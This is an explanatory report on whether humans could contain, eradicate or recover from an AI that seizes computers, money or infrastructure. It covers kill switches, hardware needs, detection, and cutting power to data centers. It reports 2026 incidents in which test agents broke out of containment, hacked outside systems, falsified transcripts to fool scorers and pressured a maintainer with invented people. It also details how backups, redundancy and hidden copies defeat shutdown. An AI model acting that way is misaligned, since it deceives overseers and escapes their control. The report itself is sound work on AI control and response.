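# Could humans physically take back resources seized by an AI?

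## What would an AI have to hold, and what would it mean to take it back?

In a partial seizure, an AI system gains unauthorised control of some computers, money or infrastructure while humans keep most of the world's resources. Such an AI is a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside the control of its developer, its operator and everyone else. Research on AI safety mostly concerns how to prevent this, and much less of it concerns what people could do afterwards. Gruetzemacher (2026) wrote *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* to fill this gap. The possible responses range from phoning a hosting company to shutting down the electricity supply of whole countries.

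Small versions of the problem occurred in 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of containment, gained unauthorised internet access, and probed or hacked outside platforms, including government websites and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Indian Express article *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describes Control Room, a software kill switch that OpenAI built afterwards. A kill switch is any mechanism prepared in advance for stopping an AI system quickly, at any level from software to electricity. Each job on OpenAI's research computers has an identification number. When a job requests output from a model, the software running the model first checks the number with Control Room, and it refuses the request if someone has stopped that job. OpenAI says a job can make progress for at most 35 seconds after the order to stop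 it.

This works because the model runs inside software that checks for permission. A copy on someone else's machines would keep running if its software never contacted Control Room.

### What a running model needs

Physically, an AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. For example, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To run it at a useful speed, an operator loads the whole file into the memory of specialised chips. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, the weights fill ten chips, and the model's working memory takes up a few more. Running thousands of copies at once, or training a successor, takes far more chips.

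The chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, and without enough cooling they slow down and then switch off. Network links carry the agent's instructions out and the results back. Somebody has to pay the rent and the power bill, and people have to replace failed parts, repair pumps and let deliveries in.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from his time at the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) lists much the same resources from the AI's side: computing power, money, automated infrastructure, and human labour, which an AI might obtain by payment, promises, persuasion or threats. Gruetzemacher counts at least five "survival dependencies": data centers, networks, power, production, and autonomous robots. He thinks an advanced AI needs all five to function worldwide, though some of them alone would be enough for it to survive in one region.

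Any of these could be a chokepoint, a physical input or place that an AI system needs and that humans can close off. Some would take effect faster than others. Cutting power or cooling stops inference quickly, unless there is backup, but leaves the weights intact on the drives. Freezing bank accounts has no effect until the next bill is due. Losing the maintenance staff may not have a noticeable effect for some time.

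### Three cases

How much of this an AI would have to hold depends on the kind of seizure, and three hypothetical cases differ enough to consider separately.

In the leased-cluster case, an agent has used a front company to rent a few hundred chips in one commercial data center, with one landlord, one address and one electricity supply. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that officials would most want a power shutdown in roughly this situation, with "a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware", but they doubt that American officials could lawfully carry one out fast enough. A highly capable agent could also be in this position. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which such a system has escaped but has not yet built up spare capacity elsewhere.

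In the scattered case, copies of an agent run on thousands of machines in many countries, some hacked and some rented under false names. Gruetzemacher argues that ubiquity, self-replication and evasion make such swarms hard to eradicate even when no single copy is sophisticated. How close this is to reality is in dispute. According to the Cybernews article *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that swarms of rogue agents could "take over the entire internet" within six to 12 months. His forecast is worth considering, but it is weak evidence because it is one executive's view and the article doesn't give his reasoning.

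In the utility case, a regional water company has for years let an AI system forecast demand, set the pumps and adjust the chemical dosing. Then the system stops following the operators' instructions and locks them out of their accounts. Everyone knows where it runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, lists three factors that affect how risky a deployment is: criticality (how important the connected systems are), access (what the AI can reach) and permissions (what it has authority to do). This deployment is risky on all three. The AI did not need to break in, because the company had already given it most of what it now holds.

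### Containment, eradication and restoration

People can succeed against a rogue AI to different degrees. Containment means stopping it from acting freely or spreading, even if some copies remain. Eradication means removing every copy that could start up again. Restoration means the owners get back the machines, money, accounts and working services that the AI took.

| Case | Containment | Eradication | Restoration |
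| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leased cluster | The landlord disconnects the racks | Technicians wipe the drives, and investigators rule out copies elsewhere | The landlord has usable machines again, and any stolen rent money goes back to its owner |
| Scattered agent | Enough hosts block it that it can no longer act or grow freely | Someone finds and deletes the last viable copy | Thousands of owners have clean machines and secure accounts |
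| Water company | Staff cut the AI's link to the pumps and run them by hand | Engineers wipe or replace every server and backup that held the weights | Full service resumes under the company's control |

Ordinary cybersecurity teams already work in nearly this order. Gruetzemacher takes his sequence from a standard incident-response guide from NIST, the US standards body, in which containment, eradication and recovery follow detection. He says an AI may survive containment, and he worries that people will lift the containment measures while a working copy remains. They would then be back where they started, possibly facing a system that has learned from its first failure.

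It is also possible to achieve one degree without the others. A missile through the roof of the leased data center would contain the agent there and might eradicate it, but would restore nothing. The water company could get its pumps back while a copy of the weights remained on a drive in another country. Unlike the other degrees, eradication is a claim about absence. An engineer can confirm that the water pressure has returned by watching it, but no similar observation would show that the last copy of the scattered agent is gone.

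For most practical purposes, then, lasting containment and restoring whatever people cannot live without matter more than eradication. Gruetzemacher makes a similar point when he writes that society can begin to recover with containment alone, though he expects recovery to go much better once the threat is gone. His "recovery" is broader than restoration because it also includes repairing the damage caused by the shutdown itself.

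### Costly or impossible

An AI could seize some resources without causing a loss of control as researchers define it. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

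The leased cluster may meet neither definition. If the landlord can be reached and disconnects it, control returns within the hour at the cost of a lost contract. The two definitions give different results for the water company. Its engineers may have a clear way to regain control, by switching the system off and working the valves by hand, and still face a city without safe water for weeks. That is extremely costly, so the case fits the International AI Safety Report's definition but arguably not the Singapore one. The wording about cost seems more useful for thinking about recovery, because applying it means asking how much recovery would cost and who would pay.

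The two documents also differ on how control is lost. The Singapore definition includes people passively ceding it. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and treats over-reliance as a separate, passive kind. The water company lost control partly in each way, because it had been comfortable delegating for years before the lockout.

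Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme on whether regaining control from an AI would be extremely costly or impossible. People need a response plan for the first case, but no such plan would help in the second. The only useful work there is to close off the AI's easiest routes to power beforehand, so that the same scenario becomes costly rather than impossible. Whether regaining control is impossible therefore depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI.

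He sorts the measures into three rough classes by how much they disrupt. Class 0 measures disrupt a single facility at most. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for instance by shutting down cloud regions or segmenting networks. Class 2 measures are widespread emergency shutdowns of power and production, which would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He expects a sharp jump in disruption between Class 0 and the other two, because an incident that spreads beyond one data center probably involves many agents or many copies, and shutting down two or three buildings wouldn't stop them. Taking back the leased cluster would require only Class 0 measures, but stopping the scattered agent would require Class 1 or 2.

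### What correction does to the argument for catastrophe

Carlsmith's report shows most clearly why any of this matters. He sets out an argument in six steps, each conditional on the ones before. By 2070, (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but look attractive anyway; (4) some of those in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them; (5) this scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans; and (6) that is an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. His 2021 probabilities were

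0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

In May 2022 he said that his overall figure had risen above 10%.

Recovery would happen between the fourth step and the fifth. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI is gaining power in unintended ways and preventing it. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will steal money and seize infrastructure, doing serious harm, and that people will contain them and repair the damage. He points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control. He therefore gives the fifth step only a 40% probability, even if all the earlier steps have happened. He multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so his total changes in proportion to this one. His 2021 total would be about 1.3% if the fifth step were 10% likely, and about 10% if it were 80% likely.

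Step five of the argument requires the disempowerment to be permanent, so it can fail even if the AI is not eradicated. An AI that is contained but still exists on a hidden drive has not permanently disempowered anyone. But Carlsmith also considers an AI with so many back-ups that removing them would take a technological "reset", such as shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. People might refuse to do that and end up sharing power with the AI instead. He thinks such a world is probably in dire shape, and he doubts it would be stable, since the AI would still have reasons to take more power.

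Correcting an early failure can lead to recalls, new laws and better safeguards. It can also mislead people into thinking they have solved the problem, when the next systems are only better at predicting which attempts humans will catch.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the support for the earlier steps, which rests heavily on the idea that power is useful to agents with many different goals. That dispute is about why an AI would seize anything, and it bears less on whether humans could undo a seizure. A seizure might also follow from a person deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system, a route that appears in the Singapore Consensus too.

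### Two starting positions

Many people's first thought is that computers are physical, and that humans control the power supply, the factories and the armies. President Trump expressed this view when he said that we "always have something to stop them", as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The more serious argument is that an AI that has captured some chips cannot easily make more, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and production takes time, and that large projects are hard to hide. Carlsmith adds that an AI could outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best human organisations, equipped with the best technology, including AI that still does what they ask. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who is prominent in warning about AI, seems to expect the first big failure to be survivable. He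 predicts a Chernobyl-like event, perhaps a temporary blackout of power or financial systems, and said that "we could recover from it", as NDTV reported in *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*.

The opposing argument is mostly that people would act too late. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI smarter than its operators would know they could shut it down, and would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until they no longer could. By the time anyone noticed, it could be running in a rogue state's data center, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. The piece also argues that companies would be slow to act, because they don't like turning off revenue and have explained away earlier warning signs. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security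 research center at Georgetown University, says in the NDTV article that emergency overrides at several layers would deal with some problems, but that no single kill switch will deal with all of them, partly because some AI runs on computers outside American jurisdiction.

In a partial seizure, humans by definition still hold most of every resource, and both camps could agree on who holds what. They disagree over whether humans can use what they hold in time and with losses they will accept. Yudkowsky and Soares's position depends on an AI out-planning its opponents before they know there is a contest, and Carlsmith's caution that better than human does not mean arbitrarily capable applies to it. The physical position depends on somebody noticing the seizure, and then on the people best placed to shut the AI down wanting to do it. In February 2026 the evidence in the International AI Safety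 Report favoured the physical side. A model in one laboratory study had copied what it was told were its own weights to new servers, but models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers. That assessment predates the summer's break-outs, so it is less reassuring now.

British foreign-ministry officials asked a researcher whether a dangerous AI could just be unplugged. The researcher came up with six properties that could make unplugging fail, most of which have familiar examples outside AI.

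- Speed: in a flash crash, trading programs drive prices down before a supervisor has understood the first alert.
- Imperceptibility: an agent takes a little computing time from each of a thousand company accounts, and no single bill looks odd.
- Robustness: a web service with servers in four cities stays up when one city loses power.
- Dependence: a government rescues a failing bank because closing it would ruin the firms that bank there.
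- Defence: a blackmailer with stolen hospital records threatens to publish them if anyone touches the server.
- Expansion: a computer worm infects new machines faster than technicians can clean the old ones.

These six come in degrees, and enough of any one can be sufficient. The leased cluster may have hardly any of them, at least in its first days. The scattered agent has robustness and expansion, while the water company has dependence, so its staff may know exactly which cable to pull and still leave it plugged in. Several can also arise without any plotting by an AI. Engineers build in redundancy because customers hate outages, and a water company lets its manual procedures lapse because the software has worked well for years.

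## Would humans notice a seizure and find the machines involved?

People can notice a rogue AI without finding the machines it runs on. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face discovered intruders in its systems in July 2026, replaced stolen credentials and announced the break-in before anyone knew that the intruders were OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face could shut the intruders out without knowing where they were running, but cutting their power or seizing their hardware would have required knowing the location.

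### The size of one running copy

An AI's machines are harder to find when it needs fewer of them. Colgan and colleagues point out that inference needs much less hardware than training, so the sites that could run a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is a large open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. It has about a trillion of them, or 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, a common data-center chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. The weights therefore just fit in one server, with about 128 gigabytes left over as working memory. An operator who wanted the model to read long documents, or to do many tasks at once, would probably use two servers. Each draws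 up to about 10 kilowatts, so one running copy needs

8 to 16 chips, drawing about 10 to 20 kilowatts.

Assuming cooling adds 30%, the total is 13 to 26 kilowatts, about as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars. A model three times as large would need about three times as much power, and its servers would still fit in a rack or two. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut the minimum to about four chips, with some loss of quality.

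Training a model takes far more chips and power than running one. In 2024 Meta used up to 16,000 chips with similar power needs to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has less than half as many weights as Kimi K2. That many chips fill 2,000 servers and draw about 20 megawatts before cooling, or 1,000 to 2,000 times as much as one running copy of Kimi K2.

A few hundred chips, as in the leased-cluster case, would be enough for a small workforce. For example, 300 chips could hold roughly 20 to 40 copies of the AI and would draw about half a megawatt with cooling, which is a lot for an office building but ordinary for one customer in a commercial data center. Each copy can also run many agents at once, because the server handles their requests in batches, so people could infer little about the number of machines from the number of agents they see.

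Running a model of this size on hacked home computers would be much harder. A good home graphics card has perhaps 24 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would have to be split across more than 40 of them. The computation for each word fragment would then have to pass through all of those machines in turn. If each hop over the internet takes 50 milliseconds, one fragment takes about two seconds and a page of text takes about 25 minutes. There are ways to speed this up, but a scattered agent would probably do better with hacked servers, or with a smaller and weaker model that fits on one card. As long as only large models are dangerous, searchers can therefore concentrate on places that have data-center chips.

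### Where investigators could look

The best place to start is the developer's logs, which can link an action to an account, a job, a time and a machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched the records of 141,006 test runs and, within a day of starting, found three break-ins by its models.

A developer won't have logs for a copy of its AI running on someone else's machines, and an AI can falsify the logs the developer does have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so that the record showed a different command from the one that had run. These were small trials,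 and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. But the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to search about 1,300 very long transcripts. The tools missed some of the falsified passages, and METR could not rule out more sophisticated cases. Colgan and colleagues imagine a worse version, in which an agent gives the company that deployed it false logs for weeks while breaking into a few hundred organisations.

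If a copy runs on rented machines, the hosting company's billing records could show who is renting which chips, since when, and how they pay, but usually not what the chips are doing. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $17,500 a month, which wouldn't look strange for a small software company. Checking customers' identities would catch some false names, but in Colgan and colleagues' scenario the agent creates new credentials under its deployer's verified billing account, so the customer on file is a real business.

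An intruder with stolen cloud credentials can also run machines at the account owner's expense. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for credentials to its Amazon cloud account, and that related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. The account owner would probably notice hundreds of extra chips on the next bill, but a large company might mistake eight extra chips for normal growth.

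Network traffic could connect an attack to a building. In the leased-cluster case, a hacked company would start with the internet address the attack came from. Public records show which network operator holds that address, the operator knows which data center uses it, and the landlord knows which customer had it at the time and which racks that customer rents. If the companies cooperate, this might take hours. But each step depends on a different company, and an attacker can add steps by routing the attack through other people's machines. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly through a hacked application that a third party ran on a commercial cloud service, so some of the trail led to a business that had nothing to do with the tests.

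When an AI hides the source of its traffic from a victim, it can make that traffic more obvious to whoever runs the machines sending it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found misbehaving agents in its own systems this way. Its *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The recipients might not have been able to trace the data, but AISI could see which of its own machines was sending it.

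The traffic from a running model is usually easy to overlook because text takes up so little space. Copying the model's weights is easier to notice. Sending a terabyte out of a building over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and security staff could set an alarm for transfers that large. However, many companies send that much data every night as backups, and weights that are free to download don't have to be copied out of the building at all.

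Power records are good for finding training sites but not single copies of an AI. A utility's meter usually measures a whole building, and one copy would use about 0.1% or less of the power in a 20-megawatt data center. A copy in a house would stand out more, because a constant 10-kilowatt load is unusual there, but cryptocurrency mining would look much the same on the meter.

Chip registries would instead record where the hardware went when it was sold. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) assess how ready such measures are. They see no technological hurdles to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, or to inspecting data centers and checking their chips against an inventory. Gathering AI chips into a small number of registered data centers is rated medium, while monitoring consumer hardware and building location-reporting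 features into chips are rated low. They want international tracking to start soon because they expect delay to make it harder.

Even a complete registry would not reveal a partial seizure carried out by hacking, because the hacked chips would still be at their registered locations and belong to their rightful owners. The registry could reveal that chips had gone missing, but it would be more useful for listing places to check once investigators suspected a seizure.

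Satellite images show new buildings, substations and large cooling equipment, so they are useful for watching training sites and chip factories. Barnett and colleagues suggest using them, along with electricity monitoring, to verify that a factory has shut down. The images would not reveal a single rack in a basement, or 300 chips in a data center that already has thousands.

The remaining evidence comes from people. Barnett and colleagues also count whistleblowers and espionage as ready to use, though they are writing about AI development projects. Something similar may work for a captured machine. A technician might wonder why a customer has never visited its own racks, or an accountant might ask who ordered the servers. This kind of evidence arrives unpredictably, but it doesn't depend on records the AI could alter.

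### How long discovery took in 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how quickly people notice. In each of the four below, a developer or tester was running the agents for itself, and the agents took unauthorised actions on outside systems.

| Incident | When it happened | Discovery | Disclosure | What the agents took | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the break-in first; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories | Many runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
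| OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI found it in mid-August | To the government on 10 September; to the public on 23 September | Health statistics in aggregate form and internal file names | Neither side knew at the time, so presumably it ended with the agent's task |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic found all three on 24 July | To the victims from 27 July; to the public on 30 July | Credentials, and access to several hundred rows of company data | One model stopped by itself, an automatic filter removed another's malicious software, and nobody noticed the rest |
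| Agents under test at AISI | 25–28 July | AISI noticed on 28 July | 4 August | Nothing that AISI has identified | AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert |

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to the right test, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal software server, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

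Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. The monitoring had worked, at least in part. People had looked at the right test but saw no reason to stop it, a problem that better sensors alone would not have fixed.

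The attack went much faster. The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. METR counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The attack had already begun to fade by the time Hugging Face cut the agents off, because a large share of the runs had ended at about the same moment on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended together.

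OpenAI then discovered, more or less by accident, that it was responsible. On 19 July it received an alert about other agents, which were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff came across Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that when OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked, it learned that they already had been. Hugging Face's own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so the two companies had enough evidence to work out what had happened once they shared their findings.

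In Australia, much of the delay came after discovery. The agent was researching public medical spending when it got around the blocks on a Medicare statistics portal, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal Medicare details. OpenAI said that the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company learned of the incident in August, according to Reporter.gr's *Νέο καμπανάκι για την ΤΝ*.

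OpenAI then waited about four weeks before sending an email to a public inbox. It says that it wanted to finish its investigation first, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, says someone at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email on 11 September. The agency told Australia's signals intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the break-in. Nothing urgent depended on those details in this case, but a rogue AI that was still active could have kept working throughout the 96 days.

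Anthropic might not have found its three incidents if OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which prompted the review. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test gave them access. In the most serious incident, which involved four runs against the same company, the model extracted credentials and reached a database. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

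AISI was the quickest to respond. It had run one exercise 122 times, and agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent invented people to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI says its general network monitoring caught this only afterwards, and monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked it sooner. Some of the activity had been going on for up to three days. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing firm disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

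Something similar happened in India. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes an official advisory of 15 October, which said that agents belonging to unnamed AI developers had read business records, some of them personal or confidential, at real Indian organisations. None of the organisations had detected this, and they found out because the developers reviewed their own records and reported it.

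Hugging Face is the main example of a victim noticing for itself. In most of the other cases, the discovery depended on the developer or tester. Harder kinds of seizure would be more difficult to discover this way. If an AI ran from a copy of its weights on rented or hacked machines, no developer would have a transcript to review, so victims and hosting companies would have to notice the seizure themselves.

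However, many of these intrusions were small, and a seizure large enough to matter would be harder to miss, because somebody would be short of money or computing power, or locked out of their own system. The operators in the water-company case would know within minutes, and they would already know the location. Outsiders can also map a scattered intrusion to some extent. Eurasia Review reports that the security firm GreyNoise identified at least 440 compromised installations, at 395 organisations in 48 countries, in a September 2026 hacking campaign that criminals directed with the help of AI. This is encouraging for containment, but the count is a minimum, and eradication would require finding every compromised installation.

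### The limits of this evidence

None of these agents seems to have been trying to keep the machines it reached. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, and METR found they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Anthropic's models mostly believed they were in a simulation, and the company says none of them copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. The companies and AISI had also switched off some of the safeguards they or the developers normally use. An AI that wanted to keep captured hardware would have reason to be quieter than agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and crashed a server. The delays in 2026 may therefore be shorter than the delay in a real seizure.

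Another reason to suspect this is that the record includes only incidents that somebody eventually found. On the other hand, the testers were not watching these runs closely, and both AISI and Anthropic have since said that they will monitor their tests more closely. They should therefore notice the same behaviour sooner in the same kind of test.

The incidents are even weaker evidence of how long it would take to find the machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could all stop their agents once they understood what was happening, because the agents were still running under their control. Nobody had to trace servers rented through a front company or persuade a foreign landlord to let them into a building.

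Even so, OpenAI's search of its own systems initially missed a model. By 23 July its staff had reported that every job using the family of models behind most of the attack was shut down. On 29 July they found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down.

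## Can cutting the electricity stop an AI data center?

An AI stops running within a fraction of a second when its servers lose power. But disconnecting a data center from the grid doesn't usually cut power to the servers, because batteries and generators take over. To stop the AI, people have to break the circuit between the backup supply and the chips, or keep fuel from reaching the site until the generators run out.

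Colgan and colleagues list six responses to an out-of-control AI in order of escalation, from monitoring to disconnection from the grid. Disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and the costliest, and they call it "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) describes the problem as mainly legal. However, even if a utility had a valid order to disconnect a data center, backup power could keep it running.

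### From the grid to the chips

A high-voltage line brings electricity to a large data center. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage, and switchgear, an assembly of heavy circuit breakers, divides the supply among buildings and halls. Inside, a transfer switch connects each section either to the grid or to the generators. The electricity then goes to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with electronics that supply power during any interruption. Cables run from the UPS to the racks, where the servers' power supplies and regulators lower the voltage to the roughly one volt that a chip uses.

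Designs vary, but people can typically break the circuit at these points:

| Where the circuit opens | Who can open it | What the servers do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-voltage line or substation | The utility, usually from a remote control room | Keep running on batteries and then generators |
| Main switchgear | The data center's electricians | Usually the same, depending on where the generators connect |
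| Grid supply and generators together | The data center's electricians | Run until the batteries are empty, usually within minutes |
| Output of the UPS | The data center's electricians | Stop at once, unless a second UPS also feeds them |
| Breakers or cords at the rack | The landlord's technicians, or anyone else with access to the rack | Stop at once, unless the rack has its own batteries |
| Emergency power-off button, if the room has one | Staff or firefighters | Stop at once throughout the area it covers |

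Servers often have two power cords on separate supplies, so opening one breaker may not shut them down. Backup batteries can also keep them running. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes two battery arrangements in *Incident Review*, its study of a 2024 disturbance. Some data centers use central UPS units that handle 2 to 5 megawatts each, so an electrician can cut off a large group of servers at the unit's output. Others use many small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts mounted in the racks, which would keep the servers running for a while after someone opened the breaker that feeds the rack.

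Staff can operate many breakers remotely, so an AI with access to the building's control software might close a breaker that staff had opened, or restart a generator they had stopped. When electricians work on a circuit, they padlock the breaker open so that nobody can close it. The same padlock would work against an AI, provided that someone who wants to shut the AI down can get into the electrical room. Shutdown equipment that relies on software is less trustworthy. In 2017, attackers got malicious software, later named Triton, into the emergency shutdown system of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

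If the cluster is leased, the landlord could switch off the breakers for the customer's racks without involving the utility, and leave everyone else's servers running.

### The first seconds and minutes

In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-center power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes how a data center responds when the grid supply falters. An electronic switch operates within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current, which lasts about 17 milliseconds on the North American grid. The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) starts feeding the servers from its batteries, and a signal goes out to start the generators. The building keeps computing without dropping a transaction.

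The batteries only have to last until the generators are running. A diesel generator typically takes about ten seconds to start and take over the load, while the batteries typically last several minutes, which leaves time for a second attempt at starting the generator. NERC also describes a design that replaces the batteries with a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning for the few seconds a diesel engine needs to start.

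If no generator starts, the servers stop when the batteries run out. People who control the building could therefore disable the generators before asking the utility to cut the line. If the utility cut the line first, they would have to stop engines that were already running, while control software might be trying to restart them.

Dense racks of AI chips can overheat within minutes once coolant stops flowing, so cooling must also continue during the changeover to generators, which have to power the pumps and chillers as well as the chips. Closing the coolant valves would therefore stop the chips without cutting their power, though it might damage them.

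### When Virginia's data centers left the grid

Colgan and colleagues say that on-site backup kept data centers running in two recent events when their grid connection "was severed". Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest concentration of data centers, has had at least three large disconnections since 2024. In the two with detailed public accounts, the data centers' own equipment disconnected them from the grid.

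The first was at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic equipment at both ends of the line tried three times to restore it, which led to six short circuits in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each cut nearby voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 megawatts of load dropped off the grid. NERC found that all of it was data centers and that utility equipment had disconnected none of it.

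Most of that load, about 1,260 megawatts, disconnected from the grid at the third voltage dip and stayed off for hours. NERC traced this to controls that some data centers use to count disturbances. Typically, after three dips within a minute, these controls switch the building to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

Accounts of the second event, on 17 February 2025, differ on its size. PJM, the company that runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C., puts it at about 1,500 megawatts. NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put it at 1,800 megawatts, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

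The third event, on 22 July 2026, was the largest that PJM has experienced. At 7:56 a.m. a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line out of service, and 2,970 megawatts of data centers switched to backup. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, but PJM gives a total of about 3,800. That is close to the drop it measured across its whole system, where demand fell by 3,779 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205. The total may be lower than the sum because some load returned between the two waves or because demand rose elsewhere. Early press reports of just over 3,000 megawatts were too low.

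PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and there was no widespread blackout. So the grid could probably withstand a deliberate disconnection of about the same size, though larger ones could harm other customers.

These events are good evidence that backup power takes over when it should, at many sites at once. They are weaker evidence of how long it can last, because nobody was trying to keep the data centers off the grid. In 2024, most of the load stayed off the grid for hours. In 2026, the local utility, Dominion Energy, said the sites had run on backup "for a very short period of time", The Energy News Beat reported in *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*.

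A utility also can't tell from its own instruments whether disconnecting a data center has shut it down, because a data center running on generators draws as little from the grid as one that is off. NERC had to ask the owners what had happened in 2024. In an emergency, officials would need someone to check network traffic, listen for generators, or go inside.

American authorities now have their own reasons to want backup power to work well. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to run on their generators during a heat wave, to free up electricity for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). PJM had by then obtained authority to call on standby generators three times that year, according to a power industry newsletter (kilovar1959 2026, *The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days*). Generators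 that run several times a year are more likely to start if a rogue AI needs them.

### How long the fuel lasts

Suppose a 20-megawatt data center stores enough diesel to run everything for 48 hours. If the generators supplied only 5% of the full load, and fuel use fell in proportion, the same tanks would last

48 hours ÷ 0.05 = 960 hours, or 40 days.

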